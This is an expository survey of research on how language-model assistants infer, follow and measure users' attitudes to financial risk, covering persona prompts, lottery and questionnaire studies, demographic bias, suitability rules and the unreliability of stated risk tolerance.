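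Developers may also see a reason for risk neutrality that individual users do not. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) imagines an automated rescue centre that can either save one person for certain or take a 50% chance of saving three. Saving the one seems reasonable in a single emergency. Across 100 independent emergencies, however, always taking the chance saves 150 people on average, and the probability of saving fewer than 100, the number saved by always choosing the certain option, is below 0.5%. Someone designing the system for all 100 emergencies should therefore prefer the gamble.

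The argument applies poorly to personal savings. A fall in the market hits every user's stocks at once, so the gambles are not independent. A good average also doesn't help the user who lost her money, because she doesn't share in the others' gains. The developer's view is more persuasive when a model makes many small, unrelated decisions for the same person.

### Mistaken and unknown attitudes

People may be wrong about the risks they want to take, and their answers to tests of risk attitude are often unreliable. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between a user's stated preferences, the preferences that best explain her behaviour, and the "deep" preferences that would best serve her values. One of their examples shows how these can differ. Many people would refuse a coin flip that wins $1,000 or loses $750, but would be more willing to accept a hundred such flips. The hundred flips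 earn $12,500 on average and have only about a 7% chance of losing money. An assistant that asked such a person about each flip separately would turn down a series that she wanted to accept.

Copying a user's past behaviour isn't a reliable way to adopt their risk tolerance either. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider real choices a better guide than hypothetical ones, but Davies warns against basing a long-term portfolio on either. He distinguishes the short-lived fear that makes investors sell in a panic from their stable, considered tolerance, and thinks an adviser should calm them and leave the portfolio unchanged. That is sensible if the adviser has judged their tolerance correctly, but an assistant that could dismiss any unwelcome instruction as panic would no longer be deferring to its user.

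The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that an assistant with no information about a user's attitude to risk should assume the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Her example is a carpool driver who finds that the back seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive them without seat belts, but not to repair the belts and arrive late. Buchak (2026) links such choices to the problem of distributing benefits and burdens among people. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that too much caution can also harm a client by depriving her of a chance at gains she wanted.

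Under the portfolio rule, giving the 77% portfolio to someone with an r of 5 costs her the equivalent of about 1.7 percentage points of return a year, compared with the portfolio that suits her. Giving the 31% portfolio to someone with an r of 2 costs about 0.7 points, so too much risk is the worse mistake, as in the $100 investment game. If the two kinds of user are equally common, the share that minimises the average cost is a compromise of 44%. Under Buchak's principle, the share would be 31% if an r of 5 was the most cautious reasonable attitude.

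Clatterbuck and colleagues lean toward off-the-shelf tools, partly because some users want to take reckless risks and partly because detailed measurements of risk attitude are unreliable. They propose asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then sorting them into five classes and specifying how the assistant should behave for each. For an international flight, users in the most cautious class would arrive six hours early, those in the middle one three hours early and those in the boldest one hour early. The assistant could then adjust to a user within one area, such as travel, without applying the adjustment to her investments.

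This would give "moderate" a definite meaning, but it would treat everyone who answers 4, 5 or 6 the same. Clatterbuck and colleagues have not tested the scheme on users, and they acknowledge that some people may be happiest with an agent whose attitude to risk differs from their own.

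## Instructing a model or giving it a persona

The simplest way to change how much risk a model takes is to instruct it. Many users would need to do so, because the 29 models that Fish and colleagues kept varied less in risk preference than people do and were slightly more risk averse overall. An unusually bold or cautious user may therefore find no model that suits her without instructions.

A prompt can convey a risk attitude to a model in three ways. It can instruct the model directly, as in "be risk-averse". It can assign a persona with a stated attitude, as in "you are a risk-averse investor". Or it can assign a persona described only by facts such as age, sex and wealth, so that the model has to infer how much risk such a person would take.

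All three can be too vague about how much risk to take. A persona can also lead the model to assume things the user never mentioned, such as that a cautious investor knows little about finance or will retire soon. If the prompt doesn't state an attitude to risk, the model may guess it wrongly.

### Personas with a stated attitude

Cho, Bae and Kim (2026), in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*, gave personas to three models and had them fill in Charles Schwab's investor questionnaire, which has seven multiple-choice questions. Two ask how long the money will stay invested and over how many years the investor will then spend it, and the answers add up to a time horizon score. The other five cover investment knowledge, willingness to take risks, types of investment owned, the likely reaction to a loss, and the range of outcomes the investor would accept. Those answers add up to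 a risk tolerance score.

The default prompt began "Suppose you are an individual investor." For the other conditions, Cho and colleagues replaced this line with one such as "Suppose you are a risk-averse individual" or "Suppose you are an individual with below average wealth". They ran the questionnaire 100 times per condition, each time in a new conversation. The table gives the average risk tolerance scores.

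| Persona | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual investor (default) | 24.7 | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Risk-averse | 11.4 | 9.7 | 9.0 |
| Risk-neutral | 21.7 | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| Risk-seeking | 39.0 | 34.0 | 38.5 |
| In their 20s | 29.9 | 24.1 | 23.3 |
| In their 30s | 27.0 | 24.0 | 20.3 |
| In their 40s | 23.3 | 22.0 | 21.0 |
| In their 50s | 19.9 | 21.1 | 15.2 |
| Below average wealth | 13.2 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
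| Average wealth | 19.2 | 17.0 | 18.5 |
| Above average wealth | 29.6 | 31.0 | 30.8 |
| No investing experience | 9.6 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| Some experience | 24.7 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Professional experience | 26.8 | 26.0 | 24.1 |

By default, Llama and Gemini scored as moderate investors and GPT-4o as a moderately aggressive one. When the prompt described the investor as risk-averse or risk-seeking, all three models' scores moved in the requested direction, by 10 to 19 points. Far more capable models have since replaced these three, so the exact scores matter less than the pattern.

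When prompted with the word "risk-neutral", the models gave scores within three points of their defaults, as if it meant "moderate". Under the portfolio rule, though, a risk-neutral investor would borrow as much as she could to buy stocks. Most users probably do mean "moderate", but a developer who used the term in its technical sense would get a much more cautious investor than she asked for.

The stated risk attitude also affected the models' answers about when the investor would need the money, although the prompt gave no date. GPT-4o's average time horizon score rose from 12.3 for the risk-averse persona to 17.8 for the risk-seeking one. Gemini's fell from 18 to 10, and Llama's hardly changed. Schwab's scoring treats a longer horizon as a reason to take more risk, so GPT-4o's invented dates strengthen the effect of the stated attitude and Gemini's weaken it. An assistant should get this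 date from the user, because it affects her risk capacity. GPT-4o and Llama also changed how much investment knowledge they gave the persona.

Most of the differences between conditions were statistically significant, but even a small difference can be significant when a model's answers barely vary between runs. Gemini's default answers were the same in all 100 runs. Running one sentence 100 times only shows how a model responds to that sentence, and it might respond differently to a user who wrote "I hate losing money".

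### From answers in character to choices

Questionnaire answers given in character are weak evidence of how a model would choose. When the prompt describes a risk-averse investor and a question asks whether she takes more or less risk than average, the model can just repeat the prompt. The score also counts knowledge and past investments, which helps explain why "no investing experience" produced lower scores than "risk-averse" in all three models. Fish and colleagues found a link between questionnaire answers and advice, but they were comparing different models without personas. When Kocielnik and colleagues shifted individual models' questionnaire answers, the models' gambling did not clearly change.

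In *AlphaAgents*, Zhao, Garber and colleagues (2025) describe a stock-picking system they built, also with GPT-4o, at the investment company BlackRock. One agent reads a company's financial reports, another reads the news, and a third studies the share price and trading volume. The agents debate until they agree on whether to buy or sell. The researchers wrote the investor's risk tolerance into the agents' instructions. In their example, the price agent recommended selling a company's shares under a risk-averse prompt, citing high volatility, and buying them under a risk-neutral one. A risk-seeking prompt gave nearly the same output as the risk-neutral one, so the researchers left it out of their evaluation.

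On the questionnaire, GPT-4o's scores for the risk-neutral and risk-seeking personas were 17 points apart. The contrast between the two studies suggests that a model can describe two attitudes very differently and still act on them in nearly the same way, but only tentatively, because the studies used different prompts.

It is also unclear how much the stock recommendations should have differed. An investor who is risk neutral in the technical sense buys shares with a high enough expected return, however volatile they are, and a risk-seeking investor would buy them too. With three attitudes and only two recommendations, at least two attitudes must get the same recommendation for any share. Asking how much of the portfolio to put into the share would be a better test.

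Lotteries can reveal smaller differences. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Risk-taking AI-Assistants suitably represent entities*, gave ten models Holt and Laury's ten choices between a safer option A and a riskier option B. They told each model to be "a highly cautious and risk-avoiding individual" or "an adventure-seeking individual who loves to take risks", and repeated each version 35 times. They define the manipulability of risk aversion (MoRA) as the distance between the two sets of answers:

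MoRA = D(HL for risk avoiding, HL for risk loving)

Each HL is a list of ten numbers, the model's average answer in each row of the test. Suppose a model picks A in the first eight rows when told to be cautious and only in the first two when told to love risk. Its answers differ in six rows, so the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the lists is √6, or about 2.4.

Eight of the ten models responded strongly to these prompts. Llama 3.1 8B hardly responded to any prompt, and DeepSeek-chat sought risk when told to avoid it. The Euclidean distance cannot detect DeepSeek-chat's failure because it doesn't show the direction of a change. A model that picked A twice when told to be cautious and eight times when told to love risk would also score 2.4. Mazyaki and colleagues acknowledge this problem and call for better measures.

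A large distance doesn't mean the model matches a user, either. To get the largest possible distance, a model told to be cautious must pick A in all ten rows. But in the tenth row, A pays a certain $2.00 and B a certain $3.85, so no amount of caution justifies picking A. A test of two extreme personas also doesn't measure whether a model can make exactly six safe choices for a user who would make six.

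A prompt may also fail to overcome a model's training. Ouyang and colleagues found that their ethical fine-tuning made models more cautious, and that this caution persisted when prompts told the models to take risks. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* reports that further training could produce a target risk attitude when prompting could not.

### Inferring an attitude from a description

Users often mention their age or job without saying how much risk they want. *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Liu, Yang and Tam, 2025) tested what models infer from such details. The study used 400 fictional people, half men and half women, spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 60. Qwen2.5-72B wrote their descriptions, including one of Hassan, a 28-year-old software engineer in Dubai who enjoys hiking in the desert and is interested in day trading.

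Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, did three tasks for each person. They first classified the person as risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse. Then, playing that person, they divided $10 between an American stock fund and a Treasury note, using past returns and standard deviations given in the prompt. Finally, still in character, they chose between a lottery and each of a series of sure payments.

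Liu and colleagues used the answers to the last task to fit a version of prospect theory, in which the value of an outcome x is

v(x) = x^α for gains, and v(x) = −λ(−x)^β for losses.

A higher α means more risk-taking with gains. A higher β and a lower λ (the loss-aversion coefficient) mean more risk-taking with losses. Someone who maximises expected value has an α, β and λ of 1.

| Result | Llama, men | Llama, women | OLMo, men | OLMo, women |
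|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as risk-averse | 24.5% | 94.5% | 16% | 90% |
| Put into stocks, out of $10 | $6.33 | $5.11 | $7.13 | $6.50 |
| Loss aversion (λ) | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

The two models labelled men and women very differently, invested somewhat differently for them, and treated them almost identically in the lotteries. The pattern for age was similar. Llama called 54% of people in their twenties and 72% of those in their fifties risk-averse, and it invested an average of $6.51 in stocks for the younger group and $4.31 for the older one. Age made no significant difference in the lotteries.

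Liu and colleagues conclude that the models can take a persona into account in simple tasks but not in complex ones. The models failed to do so in the lottery task even though the prompt included an instruction to base their decisions on the persona's risk preference. But the prompt also included the lottery's expected value, so they could easily answer without using the persona. OLMo's α, β and λ were all close to 1, as they would be if it had only compared each sure payment with the expected value.

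The sure payments were also far apart. In one example, the lottery pays $200 with a 30% chance and $100 otherwise, for an expected value of $130. The nearest sure payments above and below that are $141.42 and $125.99. Under CRRA, everyone with an r between about −1.4 and 0.56 would accept the larger payment and refuse the smaller one. Many real differences between personas would not show up in answers to a question like this.

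The researchers then tried to improve the models with direct preference optimization, a kind of fine-tuning that makes one reply more likely than another. They had the models label each persona's risk attitude, as in the classification task, and then trained them to prefer statements that matched the label, such as "It feels thrilling to place risky bets or gambles" for a risk-seeking persona.

They tested the trained models on new personas whose descriptions made their attitudes clear, such as Emma, a careful accountant who avoids speculative investments. Before the training, Llama had an average λ of 0.32 for personas like Emma and 0.42 for those who sought risk with both gains and losses, although the cautious personas should have had the higher value. After the training, the averages were 0.55 and 0.16. OLMo's averages changed less, from 1.03 to 1.09 for the cautious personas and from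 1.03 to 0.98 for the risk-seeking ones. The values of α and scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed in either model.

The training therefore put Llama's personas in the right order but left the amount of risk they take badly wrong. With a λ of 0.55, the tuned model gives losses less weight than gains even when it plays someone like Emma, whereas people typically give losses more weight. In the version published in November 2025, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025) add a Risk Disparity Score, which measures whether a model's answers show the right level of risk aversion for each persona. They again find that such fine-tuning can improve the parameters for losses.

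Personality descriptions can also shift a model's choices. *How Personality Traits Shape LLM Risk-Taking Behaviour* reports that openness affected risk-taking more than other traits did, as it does in people, but that less advanced models responded inconsistently.

### Comparing personas with real people

A model's guesses about fictional people can't be checked against actual choices. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used surveys in which 1,307 real people in Sydney, Hong Kong, Dhaka and Nanjing chose between lotteries. The researchers gave GPT-4o and o1-mini, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, each respondent's age, sex, education, income and city, and asked the models to answer the lottery questions as that person. They ran each question three times and kept the majority answer. The table shows the average r they estimated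 for the respondents and for the models playing them.

| City | People | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | – | 0.64 | – |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 1.65 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | – | 0.80 | – |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

With English prompts, GPT-4o ranked the cities correctly from most cautious (Hong Kong) to least (Nanjing). Its r was two to slightly over three times too high in every city. Even the correct ranking may not reflect knowledge of the cities, because the lotteries also differed from city to city.

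The errors are large in practical terms. One Sydney lottery had an even chance of paying 20 or 0.5. Someone with the people's average r would value it at about 7.3, and someone with GPT-4o's average r would value it at about 1.7. The second person would take the sure payment in all nine Sydney questions, including one that offered a choice between a sure 1 and a lottery paying 6.35 on average.

o1-mini came closer to the people's results, though hardly so in Dhaka, where all the respondents were taxi drivers. Song and colleagues describe both models as more risk averse than people overall, but in Hong Kong o1-mini was less so. Lim, in *Is Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk-Averse?*, compared ChatGPT's simulated answers with a human survey and found a bias toward seeking risk. A developer therefore can't correct for these errors by making every persona a little bolder.

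Chinese prompts moved the estimates further from those for the people surveyed in all four comparisons, even though most of the original data from these two cities were in Chinese. The change was largest for GPT-4o in Nanjing, where the survey used Holt and Laury's original lotteries. The average r in Nanjing corresponds to four safe choices for people, five for GPT-4o prompted in English and seven for GPT-4o prompted in Chinese. Song and colleagues suggest that the models, trained mainly on English text, miss cultural cues in Chinese. A user could therefore get a more cautious answer just because she described herself in another language.

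### Group averages and individual users

The four-city study also provides little evidence on whether a model can predict one person's attitude, because Song and colleagues estimated each respondent's r from a formula that depends only on age, sex, education and income. Two people who match on all four get the same r, even if one always gambles and the other never does. The study therefore compares groups, for people as well as for models.

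Researchers disagree on whether a model should respond to group membership at all. Mazyaki and colleagues told each model that it was a man or a woman. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-reasoner were more cautious as women, Grok-3 may have been more cautious as a man, and GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini hardly differed. Mazyaki and colleagues count greater caution as a woman as a success because women are more risk averse than men on average in many human studies. That makes sense if the aim is to simulate a survey of the population, but a correct average is of little help when an assistant has one user.

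If women were on average 0.3 standard deviations more risk averse than men, and both groups followed a normal distribution with the same spread, a randomly chosen woman would be more risk averse than a randomly chosen man only 58% of the time. Sex would account for about 2% of the variation in risk aversion, so telling an assistant a user's sex would barely improve its prediction of how risk averse that user is.

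A model can also turn a modest difference between groups into an extreme one. If 60% of women and 40% of men are risk-averse, a model that knows only a person's sex and always gives the most likely label will label all of the women risk-averse and none of the men. Liu and colleagues set their models to give the most likely answer each time, which may be one reason Llama labeled 94.5% of the women risk-averse. Qwen may also have given the men bolder jobs and hobbies when it wrote the descriptions. In either case, the fine-tuning treated these labels as correct, so it would have taught the models to repeat any stereotypes in them.

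*Evaluating AI for Finance* (2025) reports that models' risk scores for investors varied significantly when researchers changed only details that should not matter, such as country or gender. GPT-4o gave higher risk scores to Nigerian and Indonesian profiles, and no model scored consistently across regions and demographic groups.

Age and wealth are harder cases because they can affect risk capacity, so a model has good reason to suggest less risk to someone who will soon retire or has few savings. But Schwab's risk tolerance questions are mostly about what investors know, own and are willing to do, and the models' answers to them depended heavily on wealth. Gemini's score rose by 23 points between below-average and above-average wealth, almost as much as the 24 points between "risk-averse" and "risk-seeking". Cho and colleagues changed one attribute at a time, so their results don't show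 how the models would answer for a wealthy user who said she was cautious. A prompt that combined the two would test whether the model follows her stated caution or a generalization about rich people.

If a user has stated her attitude to risk, an assistant that acts for her should follow it. Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that a user can share responsibility for an assistant's decisions when it is sufficiently aligned with her, and that she may feel alienated from decisions that are much riskier or more cautious than those she can identify with. If the assistant guesses her attitude from her sex or country, she has little reason to regard its decisions as her own. For an individual user, GPT-5's behaviour in the lotteries is therefore preferable to that of the models that imitated the average woman. GPT-5 was among the models that responded strongly to a stated attitude, and it hardly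 responded to gender.

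## Investment advice for a described client

A model that follows a client's stated attitude to risk can still recommend the wrong portfolio. A client who is comfortable with risk but needs her savings for a house next year should not have them in stocks. Financial advisers have a legal duty to consider such facts. This standard, which regulators call suitability, requires advice to fit both the risk a client is willing to take and the losses she can afford.

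In the United States, the best-known suitability rule comes from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms. FINRA's *2111. Suitability* requires a broker to have a reasonable basis for believing that a recommendation suits the customer's "investment profile". The profile includes age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, investment experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and risk tolerance. The importance of each factor can vary by case, but the broker must try to obtain and analyse all of them, or document why one is irrelevant. The broker also needs a reasonable basis for believing that the customer can afford the commitment. A series of recommendations can break the rule if they are excessive together, even if each is suitable on its own.

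The rule binds brokerage firms and their staff, so it doesn't directly cover someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot about her savings. Since 2020 it has not applied to recommendations that fall under Regulation Best Interest, a federal standard for brokers who advise ordinary investors, but that regulation uses the same list of facts. The European Union's suitability requirements are in a law called MiFID II. *Same Person, Different Advice* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) cites European guidelines that require advisers to collect reliable information about a client and check that it is consistent.

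FINRA's rule doesn't specify what share of a client's money should be in stocks, so researchers can't use it to mark a portfolio right or wrong. They can test whether a model's advice changes with the client facts the rule lists.

### Which facts move the advice

*Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich, 2023) found that GPT-4's portfolios reflected an investor's risk tolerance and risk capacity but hardly responded to how long the money would stay invested. *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 32 models and 64 investor profiles. According to *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026), those models responded appropriately to stated risk tolerance.

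Ross and Lo examined whether the advice depends on much else. They described 1,000 invented clients to four OpenAI models, which divided each client's money among 20 products ranging from savings accounts to cryptocurrency. Age, income, savings, debt and the other facts varied almost independently across the clients, so the researchers could separate the effects of facts that usually go together, such as age and savings.

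For each type of investment, they then trained a surrogate model, a simpler statistical model that predicts the language model's allocation from the client's facts. The surrogate gives each fact a weight that reflects how much the prediction depends on it, and the weights add up to 1. Ross and Lo combined them into a measure of feature concentration:

FC = s₁² + s₂² + … + s_k²

Here s₁ is the weight of the first fact and k is the number of facts. FC is 0.1 if ten facts have equal weights and 1 if a single fact has all the weight. For GPT-4o's allocation to stocks, FC was 0.78. The surrogate explained 88% of the variation in that allocation, so its weights are a reasonable guide to what GPT-4o was doing. The table shows the weight of stated risk tolerance in each model's stock allocation.

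| Model | Without web search | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.2% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 53.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 51.1% |

Ross and Lo report a range of 57% to 88% across most models, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Mini fall slightly below that range in their detailed results. In all four models, stated risk tolerance had the largest weight for stocks.

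The models almost never searched the web when it was optional, so Ross and Lo required them to look up interest rates, market performance and economic conditions. Searching made portfolios more diversified, but it also made the three GPT-5.4 models' portfolios more alike across clients. Ross and Lo report that the concentration of GPT-4o's stock allocation rose by 16% with search. This looks like a sign error, because the largest weight fell from 88.2% to 80.8%, which implies lower concentration.

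Ross and Lo call the pattern "heuristic collapse" and argue that advice that depends so heavily on one fact cannot be suitable, whatever the right portfolio is. Fieberg and colleagues consider the same reliance on stated risk tolerance broadly appropriate under portfolio theory. The simple portfolio rule supports this view only for an investor with no wages or planned purchases. Ross and Lo's clients had incomes, debts of up to $2 million, as many as five dependents, and time horizons from under five years to over thirty, all of which an adviser should take into account.

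However, the weights depend on how much each fact varies among the clients, so they are not a fixed property of a model. If every client had been "moderate", stated tolerance would have had no weight. The weights are also averages, so they can't show whether a model recommends less stock to an aggressive client who needs her money in two years. A more direct test would change only her time horizon and measure how far the stock share falls.

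*One Advisor for the Whole World?* provides some evidence that models neglect a client's finances. Its author gave leading models the same portfolio problem for 21 countries, in each country's language. The models gave nearly the same advice for every country, although their explanations mentioned local conditions. They also did not account for the household's balance sheet, even when the prompt stated it. An explanation that mentions a client's circumstances is therefore poor evidence that those circumstances affected the advice.

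In a 2026 comparison by Rumpf and colleagues, which Bakshi and colleagues summarise, one model's advice was about three times as sensitive to clients' declared risk tolerance as that of professional and lay human advisers. The human figure is not an ideal to copy, because advisers do not base their recommendations only on the client. *Do financial advisors have different beliefs than lay people?*, which reports an earlier experiment by Rumpf, Haliassos and colleagues, found that advisers' own characteristics and portfolios influenced what they recommended to others. The model's greater sensitivity may therefore be partly an advantage, provided that the client's answer is accurate.

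### The same client on two different days

People often change their answer when asked the same question about risk again. Bakshi and colleagues used an American survey that asked households in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers from "substantial" risk to none. Of the 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times, 41% gave a different answer in 2009, and the correlation between the two answers was 0.47.

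The 2008 financial crisis happened between the interviews, so some of these people may really have changed their minds. But the average answer barely changed, and individual answers were also unstable in calmer times. In the Basel and Berlin data that Frey and colleagues collected, 171 people rated their willingness to take financial risks from 0 to 10, and again six months later. More than a third changed their rating by at least two points.

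To test how this affects advice, Bakshi and colleagues described 800 of the American households to seven models in October 2026. Each prompt gave the household's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007, along with one answer to the risk question. The model returned only the percentage of financial assets to hold in stocks. The researchers ran the prompt for each household once with its 2007 answer and once with its 2009 answer, and changed nothing else. They call the average difference between the two recommendations the swing.

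| Model | Swing, all households | Swing if the answer changed | Same prompt twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

All figures are percentage points of the recommended stock share. The average over all households is lower than the figure for changed answers because most households gave the same answer twice. Random variation between runs explains little of the swing (last column). Three rewordings of the prompt changed a model's swing by at most 2.5 points.

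A client can't tell that choosing the neighbouring answer would have changed her recommendation by 20 or 30 points. A company that tests its adviser on fixed personas would miss the problem too, because a large difference between the recommendations for a "cautious" and a "bold" persona looks like good personalisation.

The models respond strongly to a client's stated risk tolerance across the whole range of answers. Bakshi and colleagues tested another 100 households at every rating from 0 to 10. Raising the rating from 0 to 10 added 48 to 72 percentage points to the recommended stock share, depending on the model. At a rating of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100, regardless of age or wealth. At a rating of 10, the average stock share fell with age, from 85% for clients under 40 to 55% for those aged 60 and over.

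Because of that cap on older clients' stocks, changing an answer affects younger clients more. The average swing was 20.4 points for clients under 40 and 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. Younger people also changed their answers more often. Less wealthy households had larger swings too, but this difference mostly disappeared once the researchers controlled for age, income and education.

### How far an answer should move the advice

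Advice should respond to a client's answer to some extent, since the answer contains information about her attitude. Bakshi and colleagues used a standard method from the theory of psychological testing to estimate how much. It treats the answer x as the sum of the client's true attitude t and some noise e, which could come from her mood or a misreading of the question:

x = t + e

The answer's reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences in true attitude. The correlation between the two interviews gives an estimate of 0.47. R² is the share of the variation in answers that an adviser could predict from other facts about the client, such as her age and wealth, and it was 0.21 in the survey.

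Out of every 100 units of variation in the answers, then, 47 reflect attitude and 53 are noise. The client's facts already predict 21 of the 47, so her answer can add only the other 26. The part of the answer that her facts don't predict therefore consists of 26 units of attitude and 53 of noise, and an adviser should give it a weight of 26/79, or about a third:

λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) ≈ 0.33

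More formally, let m be the answer that the client's facts predict. The best linear estimate of her attitude is

estimate = m + λ(x − m), with λ = cov(t − m, x − m) / var(x − m).

Because the noise is unrelated to both attitude and facts, the covariance equals var(t − m). Dividing both variances by var(x) gives the formula with ρ and R².

Suppose we number the four answers from 1 (no risk) to 4 (substantial risk) and predict a 2 from the facts about a client. If she answers 3, the estimate of her risk tolerance is 2.33. A model that normally recommends 25 percentage points more in stocks for each level would then add about 8 points instead of 25.

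The method rests on five assumptions:

1. The answer is attitude plus noise, and the noise is unrelated to the attitude.
2. The noise is also unrelated to the client's other facts.
3. The model's advice changes in a straight line with the answer and the facts.
4. The correlation between repeated answers measures their reliability.
5. When a prompt says that the answer is very reliable, the model's advice shows how it thinks attitude should affect a portfolio.

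The fifth is necessary because a model might already discount the answer without being asked, and the formula would then discount it twice. Bakshi and colleagues added a note to the prompt that almost everyone gives the same answer when asked again. Five models responded about equally strongly with and without the note, which suggests that they do not normally discount the answer. Claude Haiku 5.5's response without the note was 89% as large as with it, and Claude Sonnet 5.5's was 77% as large, so these two may apply a small discount of their own. Bakshi and colleagues applied the formula to the advice that the models gave with the note and concluded that the actual swings were 2.4 to 3.3 times too large.

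Most of that factor comes from the survey, not the models. Any adviser that takes answers at face value will vary its advice about 1/λ times (three times) as much as the formula allows. The fourth assumption therefore matters a great deal, because if people's attitudes changed between 2007 and 2009, their answers were more reliable than 0.47 suggests. With a reliability of 0.57, as in the Basel and Berlin data, the models' advice varies 1.8 to 2.4 times too much. At 0.8, which is higher than the researchers have seen for any single question, six models still exceed the benchmark by a third to a half, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 roughly meets it.

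The benchmark also doesn't test whether a model is right about how a client's attitude to risk should affect a portfolio, so a model that recommended far too many stocks to everyone could pass.

### Warning the model or asking the client

The simplest remedy is a warning in the prompt. Bakshi and colleagues added a line saying that answers to the risk question are not very reliable and that about four in ten people choose differently a couple of years later. The swing fell by 4.0 to 8.7 points in six models and by 1.4 points in GPT-6.1 Sol.

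But the models moved every client toward a middling portfolio, whereas the formula calls for moving each client toward what her own facts predict. Several models also gave more weight to age. With the warning, the average recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22% for clients who said they would take no financial risk, and fell by 6 to 8 percentage points for clients who gave either of the two boldest answers.

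Asking more questions did not clearly help either. When the prompt included answers to three questions about specific investments, such as how likely the client was to put 10% of her income into a growth fund, the swing fell in most models, but the recommendations for different clients became more alike by about as much. These questions were about particular products, so better questions might have helped more. If three questions measured the same attitude with independent errors, averaging the answers would cut the 53 units of noise to about 18. The adviser could then give the average a weight of about 0.6 instead of 0.33. Bakshi and colleagues recommend this approach but did not test it.

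One experiment tested a clarifying question with 200 clients, who each had a previous answer on file and gave a new one that was a level higher or lower. The adviser asked each client which statement described her now, and whether any difference reflected a deliberate change, a misunderstanding or uncertainty. In one version, the client said she had misunderstood and her old answer still held, so the advice should have stayed the same. In another, she said she had deliberately changed her mind, so the advice should have changed. The table shows averages over the seven models, in percentage points.

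| Method | Movement when the new answer was a mistake | Movement when the change was deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| Advise at once | 33.5 | 33.2 |
| Warn that answers are noisy | 17.8 | 17.5 |
| Ask the client | 1.9 | 36.8 |

The warning gave the models no way to tell a mistake from a change of mind, so it cut their responses to both by about half. The question almost eliminated the response to a mistake and slightly increased the response to a change of mind. All seven models showed this pattern. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well as a conversation, which suggests that the information they contained made the difference.

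The researchers wrote the clients' replies in advance, and the replies effectively told the model which answer to use. The experiment shows that models will follow an explicit correction, but not that real clients can supply one. A client whose mood changed her answer may not know it. The adviser's question offered "uncertainty" as an explanation, but none of the scripted clients chose it. A new client also has no previous answer to compare with.

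*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025) studied conversations between models and 64 participants in a laboratory. The models often matched human advisers at finding out what clients wanted, but they could struggle when a client's needs conflicted. When they misjudged a client's preferences, their advice had little effect or could even direct the client to unsuitable investments. Participants were more satisfied with models that had an extroverted persona, even though those models gave worse advice, which suggests that an adviser can't rely on clients to object when it has misunderstood them.

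### When a discount overrides the client

A client who says she will take no financial risk and then receives a portfolio with 22% in stocks could reasonably complain that the adviser ignored her. Bakshi and colleagues point out that the recommendation overrides her preference if her caution is real but corrects her answer if it was a mistake, and that one answer can't show which.

This problem would remain if the models applied the formula perfectly. Suppose a client's facts predict an answer of 1.6 and she answers 1, the most cautious option. The formula puts her attitude at 1.4, so a model that adds 25 points per level would recommend about 10 points more in stocks than it would from her answer alone, because people of her age and wealth are usually more willing to take risks than she says she is. The formula partly replaces her stated attitude with one predicted from her circumstances,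 much as an assistant does when it infers a client's attitude from her sex or country.

The discount makes statistical sense because pulling estimates toward the average makes them more accurate across many clients. But while this helps clients with typical attitudes, it gives a client who really is unusually cautious a worse estimate nearly every time she answers.

Wrongly raising the client's stock share would also cost her more than wrongly leaving it alone. Under the portfolio rule, with the earlier figures of 5% for excess return and 18% for volatility, a stock share of 4% suits someone with an r of about 39, and 22% suits someone with an r of about 7. If the client's caution is real, moving her from 4% to 22% costs her the equivalent of about 2.0 percentage points of return a year. If her answer was a mistake and 22% would suit her, leaving her at 4% costs about 0.4 points. If these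 were the only two possibilities, the move would be worth making only if the chance that her answer was a mistake was above about 85%.

However, an r of 39 is so extreme that the model may have misinterpreted the client. "Not willing to take any financial risks" could mean that she refuses to own stocks, or that she fears losing everything. Telling her how much she could lose with each portfolio and letting her choose would help clarify what she meant.

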